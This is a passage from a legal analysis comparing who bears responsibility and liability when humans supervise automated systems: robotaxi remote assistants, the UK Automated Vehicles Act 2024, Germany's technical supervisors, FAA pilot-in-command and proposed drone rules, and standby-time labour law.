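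The companies mainly reply that the vehicle does not have to follow advice from remote staff. McNamara described a Waymo that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Nalevanko made the same point about Zoox, whose cars are designed not to act on guidance that conflicts with their surroundings. This protects against obstacles the car can detect for itself, but it helps less when the car requests help because it cannot interpret what it has detected.

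NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. The software could have rejected the answer, but nothing blocked the road, and the only reason to stay stopped was the school bus's signals, which the software had not identified with confidence.

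The assistant's wrong answer was not the only problem. The month before, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software after other failures to stop for school buses. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin school district counted at least 19 incidents and that they continued after the recall. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. If a child had been hit, a lawyer could have blamed the assistant, the software, or Waymo's decision to let the car proceed after a single answer. Koopman cites an earlier case, from January 2024, in which a Waymo ran a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong command. A moped rider fell, apparently while reacting to the car, but no injuries were reported.

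Koopman also responds to the claim that cars consult humans only out of caution. He argues that the car would have no reason to ask if the answers never changed what it does, and that when an answer does change it, the person who gave that answer played a part in the result.

Remote staff also take on duties that a narrow definition of driving leaves out. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A human driver would have had to stop and get help. Koopman thinks such work can matter more for safety than responding to a car's requests for guidance, because damaged sensors may leave the software unable to determine whether it is safe to move. Telling the car to pull over could kill a person trapped under it.

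*Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* warns that making remote workers personally responsible could turn them into what Elish calls moral crumple zones, leaving them to carry the blame alone. The paper favors holding the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged, even if the computer acted on bad advice, because it accepted that advice. The paper also says that software that cannot cope should hand the whole task to a qualified human driver.

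This seems the better solution for compensation. The victim would not have to find out whether an assistant or the software made the mistake, and the company that designed how the two work together would pay. California's notices already apply this approach to traffic violations, but they don't compensate injured people.

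## British and German statutes on who must watch a self-driving vehicle

Britain and Germany have legislated in advance that a self-driving vehicle does not need anyone to watch it. Under the British statute, a vehicle that needs someone to watch it does not count as self-driving, so the person at the wheel is still driving it. German law allows a vehicle to drive itself in an approved area without constant monitoring, but a human "technical supervisor" must respond when the vehicle sends a signal. The British rules mainly determine who is punished, while the German rules also affect who pays.

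### The monitoring test

Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. To pass the Act's "self-driving test", a vehicle must have a feature that is intended to let it travel this way and that enables it to do so safely and legally. The transport secretary applies the test to particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in towns.

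Whether someone is monitoring a vehicle under the Act depends on why they are watching. A passenger who looks at the road out of curiosity does not plan to intervene, and an employee who checks a map for stranded cars does not plan to intervene immediately, so neither is monitoring. Uber's operators in Arizona, who had to keep their hands hovering above the wheel, were monitoring in the Act's sense.

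The self-driving test concerns what a vehicle is capable of. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), a vehicle fails if its safety or legality requires an individual to monitor it. Someone who watches a capable car by choice therefore does not change its status or their own, even though the definition, read literally, means that a motorist could stop a car from travelling autonomously just by watching it closely.

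The test comes from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. According to the Department for Transport, they held three rounds of consultation between 2018 and 2020 and made 75 recommendations in January 2022. The commissions reasoned that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it, which agrees with the experiments on vigilance. They regarded a car that is safe only when someone watches it as driver assistance, however well it steers. When a car is safe without a watcher, they thought it would be unfair to punish the person in the seat for not watching, and they wanted that person only to remain receptive to a clear alert.

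The Act also addresses the complaint that manufacturers market driver assistance as autonomy. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous driving" to market a vehicle to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). They may still use "autonomous emergency braking", because it describes a single feature and does not suggest that the car drives itself.

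### The user-in-charge

Some cars will be able to drive themselves for only part of a journey and will need a person who can drive the rest. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls that person the "user-in-charge" while an authorised self-driving feature of this kind is engaged, provided they are in the vehicle and in a position to control it but are not controlling it.

A user-in-charge commits no offence that arises from the way the vehicle is driven. This immunity covers dangerous and careless driving, even if someone dies, as well as the car's signals and lights. It would not have helped Kevin Aziz Riad, because Tesla's Autopilot required him to watch the road.

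For every other purpose, the Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The immunity does not cover a driver's condition or qualifications, so a user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence is still breaking the law. The Department for Transport adds that they must stay awake and in the driving seat, insure the vehicle, check that it is roadworthy, secure any load and make sure children wear seat belts. They may not use a mobile phone, even though they may lawfully ignore the road.

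Parliament could thus keep the rules on fitness and drop punishment for bad driving without deciding whether the person is "really" driving.

A user-in-charge loses the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised locations or circumstances, or if they know that someone else has done so. The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences if the user voluntarily leaves the vehicle where it stopped. Someone who moves to the passenger seat, as Wang did in China, still counts as the driver until another person takes over or the feature disengages. They seem to lose the immunity when they move, because it protects only a user who is in a position to take control.

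The Act also makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a careful user when the feature was engaged. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle's condition causes a death. The offence punishes users for failing to check the car before handing over control, but creates no duty to watch it afterwards.

### The transition demand

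The car can end the immunity by issuing a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives no number of seconds. It tells the transport secretary to make rules designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who may lawfully be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
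- the period is long enough to prepare and take control
- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally during that period
- the car gives a further alert when the period ends
- the car deals safely with a user who has not responded

The immunity lasts until the period ends. An alert a fifth of a second before impact, like the one in Tempe, could not end the immunity. Under the Act, a user who takes over and immediately faces a problem the car created is also not liable for the result, unless their driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

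In one respect, the British Act protects the user more than the engineering definition in SAE's J3016 would. Under J3016, a Level 3 user is expected to notice an obvious failure such as a burst tyre, even without an alert. Under the Act, the user is immune for failing to take over until the car issues a transition demand, so the car has to detect the burst tyre or cope with it.

A defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had expired. The car's records will presumably be the main evidence. The Act requires each authorisation to make clear which feature, if any, is engaged at any moment.

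### Vehicles with no user-in-charge

Driverless taxis and delivery vehicles may have nobody on board who could drive. They will need a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator". Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this operator is meant to have "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during a journey. The role, which the Department for Transport compares to a bus operator's, includes knowing where the vehicles are, maintaining them and insuring them. A separate "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

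The monitoring test also applies to people at remote desks, because "an individual" need not be in the vehicle. A robotaxi fails the test if it is safe only while an employee watches its video feed, ready to brake. The operator must still detect problems, but it could use software, or staff who look for stopped vehicles and lost connections.

The Act defines no role for an employee who monitors vehicles from a desk, unlike California's rules, which define remote drivers and remote assistants. The Act places its regulatory duties on the licensed operator and makes it a crime to run a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

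### How much of the British Act applies

Most of this was not yet law in mid-2026. Parts of the Act have taken effect in stages:

| Provision | Position |
|---|---|
| Self-driving test, authorisation and operator licensing | Not in force by June 2026 |
| User-in-charge and immunity | Not in force by June 2026 |
| Offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts, extended to software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
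| Most rules on permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Restrictions on marketing terms | In force from 7 January 2027 |

The dates for the tampering and passenger permit provisions come from Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* and its companion entry, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government was consulting on a draft until 9 September 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons.

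London's first robotaxi service did not use the new permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Wayve's cars, which carry Uber passengers, have private hire licences and therefore legally need a human. That person has no immunity under the 2024 Act and remains the driver under the reasoning courts have applied to driver assistance.

### Germany's technical supervisor

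Germany legislated earlier, amending its Road Traffic Act in 2021 (sections 1d to 1l) to allow Level 4 vehicles in operating areas that the authorities have approved. *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, from the law firm Luther, explains that these vehicles need no driver, but a natural person must act as technical supervisor so that someone can step in during an emergency.

The vehicle must be able to drive "ohne manuelle Eingriffe und ständige Überwachung", without manual intervention or constant monitoring, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. This resembles the British test. But German law also says what the person at the desk must do. Section 1f requires the supervisor to:

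- assess an alternative manoeuvre when the vehicle signals one, and approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic
- deactivate the automated driving immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- assess signals about the condition of the vehicle's equipment and take any safety measures needed
- contact the occupants immediately when the vehicle goes into its "minimal-risk condition", and make the situation safe

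The minimal-risk condition is a stop in the safest place available, with the hazard lights on. The vehicle must enter this condition by itself if it reaches the limits of its system, develops a relevant fault or loses its radio connection. It must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse any that would endanger people. In J3016's terms, the supervisor is therefore much closer to a remote assistant than to a remote driver. Hans and Walter describe the supervisor as someone who is responsible for compliance with traffic law but does not permanently monitor the driving.

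A 2022 German ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical background, such as an engineering or technician's qualification, as well as training on the system and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. This is a high standard for someone who does not drive, and well above California's for remote assistants. The technical requirement makes more sense for someone judging faults than for someone judging traffic.

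Most of the organisational duties fall on the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it. The keeper must maintain the vehicle, check it every day before it sets off, and buy liability insurance that also covers the supervisor. In *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe that a private person could hardly meet these duties, so the law seems written for commercial fleets.

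These rules are largely untested. In April 2026, the German vehicle authority told the parliamentary research service that no vehicle had a Level 4 operating permit, although companies were running trials under separate test permits.

### People Germany still counts as drivers

Unlike the technical supervisor, a person at the wheel of a German Level 3 car counts as its driver. The Road Traffic Act, in the text published by Haufe, applies that term to anyone who activates such a system and uses it to control the vehicle, even while they are not steering. Drivers may turn their attention away from traffic, but they must take over without delay when the system requests it, or when they notice, or should notice, that the conditions for using it no longer hold.

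Under the "should notice" wording, a German driver can be blamed in cases where a British user-in-charge would have immunity. If the car drives into weather that its system cannot handle and issues no alert, a German court could ask whether the driver should have noticed the weather, while a British court would have to ask only whether the car had issued a transition demand. The British rule is easier for the user to follow, but the German rule adds a second safeguard, though an unreliable one because the driver may lawfully have been looking elsewhere.

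Few German drivers will face this problem for now. Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold Level 3 systems as an option for about €6,000, but both announced early in 2026 that they would drop them because demand did not justify the cost.

Germany also treats remote drivers as drivers. An ordinance in force since 1 December 2025 lets a person steer and brake a vehicle on public roads from a control desk, and that person must meet a driver's obligations. A technical supervisor at a similar desk instead approves manoeuvres that the vehicle carries out itself. Shi and colleagues describe "event-based" remote driving, in which a remote driver takes over from the automation for one difficult stretch and then hands control back. If the law allowed the same employee to be both technical supervisor and remote driver, they would be the driver only while controlling the vehicle.

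### The treaty's driver requirement

British and German laws also had to comply with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, which seemed to rule out vehicles with nobody in control.

Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which took effect in July 2022, deems the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver to be satisfied while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on its operation. This exemption applies only in countries whose law permits the system. The treaty therefore doesn't specify who must monitor the vehicle, or whether anyone must.

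Germany's law came into force a year before this change. The bill's explanatory memorandum, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, cites the lack of harmonised international rules as a reason for national legislation. The older treaty wording probably also helps explain why Germany required a natural person who could switch the automation off.

### An ignored alert

Suppose a self-driving car on a British motorway issues a transition demand, and the user-in-charge ignores it and keeps reading a novel. If the car hits someone before the transition period ends, the user has not committed a driving offence. If it hits someone later, whether the user has committed one depends on what the car did.

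Perhaps the car slowed and stopped as its authorisation required, but it did so in a live lane, where a motorcyclist hit it. The user's immunity has ended, and prosecutors could charge the user with careless or dangerous driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not attribute the car's behaviour to a user who did not cause it, so the charge would have to be based on the user's failure to take over. As in Riad's case, the prosecution would not need to prove a separate duty to act.

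But the user keeps the immunity if the car instead breached its requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive user and swerved into the motorcyclist. Once the user produces enough evidence of such a breach to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The company responsible for the car's driving could face civil penalties or an order to provide redress. This division of responsibility seems fair, because a system that lets people stop watching has to allow for some who respond late or not at all.

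If a German robotaxi signals that its supervisor must deactivate it, and the supervisor ignores the signal, the car might keep driving and injure a cyclist. The supervisor is not the driver, so a prosecutor would probably charge them with negligently causing injury by omission, relying on section 1f for the duty to act. The prosecutor would also have to prove that a prompt response would have prevented the injury. That could be difficult, because the vehicle should have stopped by itself.

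| Who ignored the alert | Who may be punished | Who pays the victim first |
|---|---|---|
| British user-in-charge | The user, after the transition period, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response | The vehicle's insurer |
| Employee of a British no-user-in-charge operator | The company, through regulatory sanctions; the employee under the general criminal law, for example for gross negligence manslaughter | The vehicle's insurer |
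| German Level 3 driver | The driver, if negligent | The vehicle's insurer |
| German technical supervisor | The supervisor, if negligence caused the harm | The vehicle's insurer |

The insurer pays first in every case, which matters more to the victim than the driver's status does. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which is already in force, makes the insurer liable (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026). The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

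In Germany the keeper is strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, and a software failure is not normally an excuse. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For an automated vehicle, this liability is capped at €10 million for personal injury, twice the ordinary limit. To recover more, the victim would have to prove fault or a defective product, and whether the supervisor had been careless could then matter.

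The person's classification also affects that part of the claim. German law presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, including a Level 3 driver who ignored a request to take over. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that this presumption does not cover a technical supervisor, so the victim must prove carelessness. They also report that insurers who have paid often struggle to recover the money from manufacturers, because software errors are hard to prove and access to the data is limited. The keeper's premiums may therefore pay for a manufacturer's mistake.

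## Pilots and drone supervisors who command without touching the controls

British law does not blame the person in the driver's seat for how a car drives itself when nobody needs to watch it. In US aviation law, however, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight even when an autopilot or another pilot has the controls.

### Who operates an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, defines "operate" broadly. Under eCFR's *General definitions*, to operate an aircraft is to "use, cause to use or authorize to use" it for air navigation, with or without a legal right to control it. "Person" includes companies, so an airline operates the aircraft its pilots fly. A rule that no person may operate an unairworthy aircraft therefore binds the airline as well as the crew.

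The same regulation defines the pilot in command as the person who has "final authority and responsibility" for the operation and safety of the flight, has been designated for that role, and holds the appropriate ratings. The definition does not mention touching the controls. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets the pilot in command break flight rules as far as an emergency requires, though the FAA may ask for a written report.

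Someone who watches a flight is therefore operating the aircraft if they command it or authorised its use, but watching alone is not enough. A pilot can also operate an aircraft without being its "operator". NATA (2017), an air transport trade association, explains that in business aviation the operator is generally whoever owns or leases the aircraft for their own purposes, not the professional they hire to fly it.

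This broad definition suits safety rules better than compensation rules. Another federal statute protects many owners and lessors from accident liability when they neither possess the aircraft nor control its operation.

### Handling and command on the same flight

Pilots log flight time to show that they have enough experience for a certificate or rating. The FAA's logging rules let a pilot with the right rating log time as pilot in command while they are the "sole manipulator of the controls", even if someone else commands the flight.

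Suppose two qualified pilots fly a small aircraft for an hour and agree that one will command while the other does all the flying. The pilot who flew may log the hour as pilot in command, but the one who commanded generally may not, even though the FAA would hold that pilot responsible for the flight.

The result changes if the friend at the controls is practising instrument flying and wears a hood that blocks the view outside. The FAA then requires a safety pilot to watch for other aircraft. If the safety pilot also agrees to command the flight, both friends may log the hour as pilot in command. The friend flying logs it for handling the controls, and the safety pilot logs it for commanding a flight that needed two pilots, even if the safety pilot spent the whole hour looking out of the window.

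Airline crews divide the work in a similar way on every flight. One pilot is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring". The captain can take on both roles at different times and remains in command either way.

The NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, set out the limits of this responsibility in *Administrator v. Fay and Takacs* (1992). A captain may escape a penalty for a colleague's mistake if the task belonged to the colleague and the captain had no separate duty or ability to check it and no reason to doubt the colleague's work. A captain who relied on an autopilot would find it hard to use this defence after a collision, because every pilot has a separate duty to look out for other aircraft.

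### The collision in *Brouse*

On 18 July 1947 a US Army "Black Widow" fighter flying on autopilot at 220 mph hit an Aeronca Cub, a light aircraft, over Wauseon, Ohio. The collision killed the Cub's owner and pilot, Walter Hyde Jr., and his passenger, Joanne Kyle. Claimants on behalf of both victims sued the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence.

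In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), an army pilot testified that he had kept a constant lookout, checking every direction at 15-second intervals, and had never seen the Cub he hit. He did not know about the collision until he returned to base. Judge Freed found that the collision resulted from the army plane's failure to keep a proper lookout and follow the flight rules. He held that "those in charge of a plane under robot control" have an "unavoidable" obligation to keep a constant lookout, particularly when crossing an established airway.

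The judge did not explain whether he disbelieved the pilot or thought that looking every 15 seconds was not enough. At 220 mph, the fighter covered about nine-tenths of a mile in that time. Either way, engaging the autopilot did not reduce the pilot's duty to watch. A New Jersey court later similarly treated a motorist using cruise control as still driving. *Brouse* is more useful for monitors who are not drivers, because the judge based the duty on being in charge.

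The decision has limited authority because it came from a trial court and the short opinion cites no precedent for the lookout duty. Judge Freed also did not consider how long anyone can keep a constant lookout while a machine flies, although Mackworth had published his clock experiment the year before. The case concerned only compensation. Freed awarded a total of $19,882.50 against the government, and the pilot was not a defendant.

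### One remote pilot for each drone

The FAA applied the same idea of command to drones in Part 107, its rules for commercial and other non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds. A "remote pilot in command" must hold an FAA certificate and is directly responsible for the flight. Someone without a certificate may work the controls if the remote pilot in command supervises them directly and can take over immediately. A trainee can therefore fly an entire mapping job while the remote pilot in command stands next to them without touching the controls.

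Under Part 107, no one may act as remote pilot in command, work the controls, or serve as a visual observer for more than one drone at a time. AVweb's *Part 108’s Implications for Drone and GA Safety* calls this the "one-person, one-drone model". The pilot who answers for a drone can therefore command no other unless the FAA waives the limit, as it has for light shows in which one pilot commands hundreds of drones.

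### The proposed rules for drones out of sight

On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would cover routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight, where the aircraft is too far away for the person responsible to see it. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds could fly at or below 400 feet for work such as deliveries, crop spraying and surveying. Nobody involved would need a pilot's certificate.

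The drone news site DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's argument that the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous, and that a drone has no responsible person aboard who could take control. The agency therefore proposed a "corporate responsibility model", under which the company must ensure safe operation and employ qualified people, and two jobs would replace the remote pilot in command.

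| | Remote pilot in command, Part 107 | Operations supervisor, proposed Part 108 | Flight coordinator, proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for | The flight | Safety and security of all the company's drones | Overseeing flights directly and intervening if necessary |
| Qualification | FAA certificate, with a knowledge test but no flying test | Training, experience or expertise, which the company checks | Five hours' experience with the model in the past 12 months |
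| Means of control | Usually a hand controller | None required | Simple commands, such as changes of speed, altitude and heading |
| Drones at a time | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | The whole fleet | Depends on the manufacturer's instructions |

The flight coordinator comes closest to a passive monitor, and some flights might not have one. The FAA describes the job as required for companies with an operating certificate, but DroneXL reads the full proposal as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions call for one. If the FAA accepted a design that needed no coordinator, the drone could fly without anyone watching it.

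The operations supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority" over every drone the company flies. The existing rules describe the pilot in command of a single aircraft in almost the same way. But Pilot Institute, a training company, reports that a delivery company with a basic permit could have up to 100 drones. A company with a larger fleet would need an operating certificate, which, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), also requires a safety management system, an FAA-accepted training programme and more oversight. Nobody can follow 100 flights as a captain follows one, so a supervisor's authority would consist mostly of hiring, training and deciding when to fly. These duties are closer to those of a British no-user-in-charge operator than to a pilot's.

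People in both jobs would be limited to 14 hours of work a day and 50 a week, with ten hours of continuous rest before a shift and one day off a week. The FAA would limit their hours without first deciding whether they are pilots. Its trucking counterpart has not yet set such limits for remote assistants. A 14-hour day still seems too long for anyone whose main task is to watch a screen, because vigilance fades quickly.

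### Objections from pilots

The FAA received over a million comments, according to the magazine FLYING, and pilots objected to the looser training and oversight. A coalition that includes the pilots' association AOPA asked the agency to require key personnel to be certified. A counter-proposal that DroneXL (2025) published would keep most of Part 108 but add a category of low-risk flights, controlled by hand or following simple programmed routes, with a certificated remote pilot in command.

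The FAA reasonably argues that a coordinator who can change only a drone's speed, height and direction does not need a pilot's flying skill. But a certificate also shows that a person knows the airspace rules, and the FAA can suspend it if that person is careless. Under the proposal, the agency would have to rely on the company to train its workers and remove bad ones. This works if the company has more to lose from a suspended permit than from an occasional accident.

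The proposal would also change who has to yield. At present, drones give way to all crewed aircraft. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that under Part 108, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. The exceptions include aircraft landing or taking off at airports, flying in certain busy airspace, or flying over the most densely populated areas. The judge in *Brouse* found no evidence that the Cub's pilot was at fault. Under the new rule, if a pilot in a similar aircraft without a transmitter hit a delivery drone over open country, the drone company could argue that the pilot should have seen the drone and given way.

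None of this is law yet. Ryan reports that on 3 December 2026 the final rule was still under White House review, where it had been since 10 July, and that the FAA's statutory deadline was 7 December. The agency reopened public comment in January, but only on right of way and the devices that broadcast an aircraft's position. That gives no reason to expect changes to the two jobs, but the final text could still alter them.

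### When command justifies responsibility

Holding the commander responsible works fairly well in a cockpit because pilots have long training, the legal authority to overrule anyone on board, and only one aircraft to look after. They usually have a colleague who checks their work, and they have a strong personal interest in landing safely. Victims and regulators know whom to ask about the flight and don't have to work out whether the pilot or the autopilot moved the controls.

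But a pilot also needs to know what the automation does. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes followed, killing 346 people in total. Blaming the crew alone after the first crash, on the grounds that the captain had formal authority, would have been unfair and would have made them what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

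Monitors in the road and truck cases have some of a pilot's advantages but rarely all of them. Motorists who use driver assistance have full authority over one car but little or no training in supervising the system. Rafaela Vasquez had training and authority but no colleague beside her. Remote assistants for robotaxis have training but can usually only advise. Part 108 would give the operations supervisor authority over more aircraft than one person can watch. People who supervise many AI agents face the same problem.

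Blanks, Cook and colleagues, in a paper for the standards body ASTM, call for a reassessment of accountability, authority and responsibility as aircraft become more autonomous. A hypothetical collision under the proposed rules illustrates the need. Suppose a flight coordinator is watching 20 drones and two send warnings at the same moment. The coordinator deals with one first, and the other hits a light aircraft. The coordinator was on duty and could have intervened, but a reasonable person in the same position might have made the same choice. The supervisor had final authority but may not have known that the flight was in trouble. If 20 drones were too many, the mistake lay with the manufacturer that approved the ratio or the company that assigned the staff, and a victim should be able to claim against them without proving that either employee was careless.

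## Paid standby time and content moderators

Labour law governs wages and rest, so the question is usually whether the hours belonged to the employer or to the worker, and seldom who operated a machine. A flight coordinator whose 20 drones need no help all day has still done a day's work. Someone who watches a screen for a whole shift is plainly working, but standby is harder to classify because the worker may read, eat or sleep until an alarm goes off. Courts developed most of the rules in cases about firefighters.

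### Fire guards who mostly waited

The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires a minimum wage and, for many workers, pay at one and a half times the normal rate after 40 hours a week, but it doesn't limit how long adults may work. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Armour & Co. v. Wantock* (1944), fire guards at a Chicago soap factory claimed overtime for their nights. They looked after the firefighting equipment from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., then stayed until 8 the next morning in the company's fire hall, which had beds, radios and cards. Alarms and repairs took less than half an hour a week on average, but the guards could leave only to eat at a nearby restaurant, and they needed permission for that.

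The court rejected Armour's argument that playing cards was not work because work meant exertion. "Readiness to serve may be hired, quite as much as service itself," Justice Jackson wrote. He cited an earlier case in which delayed railway crews, limited by law to 16 hours on duty, had counted as on duty because they could not leave. The court upheld a compromise that counted all the time except the usual hours for sleep and meals. One guard recovered $505.67 in overtime and another $943.07, and each received the same amount again in damages.

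Armour's insurance department had asked for the guards because they allowed the factory to get insurance with twelve fewer watchmen. By the same reasoning, a company that employs someone to watch an AI system mainly to satisfy its insurer would owe that person wages.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) on the same day. Seven men at a Texas packing plant spent three or four nights a week in or near a fire hall, where they could sleep or play pool. No fires broke out in the period they claimed pay for, and the company paid them 50 cents, later 64, for each alarm they answered. The lower courts rejected the claim because they thought such waiting could not be work. The Supreme Court called this a legal error and sent the case back without saying who should win. The trial court had to decide whether the men were "engaged to wait" or had "waited to be engaged" from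 their agreement with the company, how both sides had behaved, and how the waiting related to the job.

Those two phrases describe a result more than a method for reaching it. The federal official who administered the Act suggested a more practical approach, asking how free the worker was to do personal things and how long the quiet periods lasted. His bulletin gave the example of a telephone operator with a switchboard in her home who usually slept for several hours without interruption, and whose quiet hours need not count as work time.

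Later American cases also depend heavily on how often workers are called. In *Renfro v. City of Emporia* (1991), a federal appeals court counted standby at home as work for firefighters who had 20 minutes to reach the station and averaged three to five calls a day. In *Bright v. Houston Northwest Medical Center* (1991), another court refused to count it for a hospital repairman with a similar time limit, because he could go shopping or stay at home as he liked.

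### When standby counts in the EU

The EU's Working Time Directive protects health and safety by limiting the working week to an average of 48 hours and requiring 11 consecutive hours of rest a day. Every hour counts as either working time or rest. The directive does not govern pay for standby, so a worker who wins a ruling that standby is working time may gain more rest but no more money.

Under EU law, if the employer requires someone to wait at a workplace away from home, the whole period is working time, even if the person sleeps through it. *Armour*, by contrast, allowed the employer to exclude time spent sleeping. How hard the person works is also irrelevant under EU law, which helps anyone paid to monitor a system that rarely fails.

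In *Matzak* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a volunteer firefighter's standby time at home was working time. Rudy Matzak worked for a private company and volunteered as a firefighter in the Belgian town of Nivelles. While on standby, he had to stay at home and be able to reach the fire station within eight minutes. The court reasoned that these two requirements together greatly restricted what else he could do. It left the question of his pay to the Belgian courts.

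The technician in *Radiotelevizija Slovenija* (2021) kept television transmitters running in the Slovenian mountains. After a 12-hour shift, he spent six hours on standby. He received 20% of his normal pay for those hours, according to *Does Stand-by Time Count as Working Time?* (Zahn, 2021). He had to answer the phone and be able to return to the site within an hour. He was free to leave, but the site was so remote that in practice he lived there.

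*CJEU Case C-344/19 / Judgment* (2021), a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), reproduces the test. Standby like his counts entirely as working time only if its constraints affect the worker's freedom to use the time "objectively and very significantly". *A period of stand-by time according to a stand-by system* (2021), a press summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that only constraints imposed by the employer, the law or a collective agreement matter, so the lack of anything to do on a mountain is irrelevant. The court left it to the Slovenian judges to apply the test, but his case was much weaker than Matzak's because he had an hour's notice and was free to leave.

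CESI (2021), a trade union confederation, described the ruling as a return to *Matzak*. Zahn thinks it reversed the presumption in *Matzak* that standby at home is working time, and she complains that the court gave no cut-off. She finds it hard to imagine a worker with less chance for leisure than the technician, yet even his case remained undecided.

Under European Commission guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union (2023), standby normally counts in full as working time if the worker has only "a few minutes" to respond, or if calls are frequent and take a significant time to deal with. An employer can still avoid this by giving the worker enough leeway. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court defines the scope of the concept of ‘working time’* (2021) describes a Dublin firefighter who had ten minutes to reach his station. His standby could still count as rest,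 because he could wait wherever he liked, miss a quarter of the calls and drive a taxi while he waited.

### Eight minutes to answer an alert

Suppose a supervisor works 40 hours a week in an office and also spends two 12-hour nights on standby at home. If the company's AI system raises an alert, the supervisor has eight minutes to log in and deal with it.

The supervisor has eight minutes to respond, as Matzak did, but only has to open a laptop, whereas he had to travel to a fire station. That limit is not very restrictive if the supervisor can take the laptop to a restaurant or a friend's house, but it is much more restrictive if security rules require the supervisor to use one computer at home.

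| Arrangement | United States: paid time? | EU: working time? |
|---|---|---|
| Watches a live screen at home all night | Yes | Yes |
| Waits at the office, where there is a bed | Yes, possibly without sleep and meals | Yes, including sleep |
| Waits at home by one secure computer, with several alerts a night | Probably | Probably |
| Waits anywhere with a laptop, with one alert a month | Probably not | Uncertain |

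The last arrangement is uncertain in the EU because eight minutes may be only "a few", and rare alerts do not make up for a time limit that is too short. The employer could reply that the Dublin firefighter had only two minutes more and had to travel. That seems persuasive for waking hours, but it is weaker at night, when a person who may have to respond within eight minutes can do little except sleep near the laptop.

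If the standby counts as working time in the EU, the supervisor has worked 64 hours that week. An eight-hour day followed by a 12-hour standby would also leave only four hours for rest, so the company would have to reorganise its rota. If the standby is rest, only the time spent on alerts counts as working time, though the employer still may not schedule standby so often that it damages the supervisor's health.

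In the United States, a supervisor who earns $30 an hour for all work and qualifies for overtime would be owed $1,080 for the 24 hours. But many software professionals are exempt from overtime, so the finding might not entitle them to any extra pay.

The frequency of calls matters in both systems, and for an AI system it depends partly on how sensitive the company makes its alerts. A company that wanted to keep standby cheap could raise the alert threshold to disturb its supervisors less often, but more problems would then go unreported.

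### Moderators and automated filters

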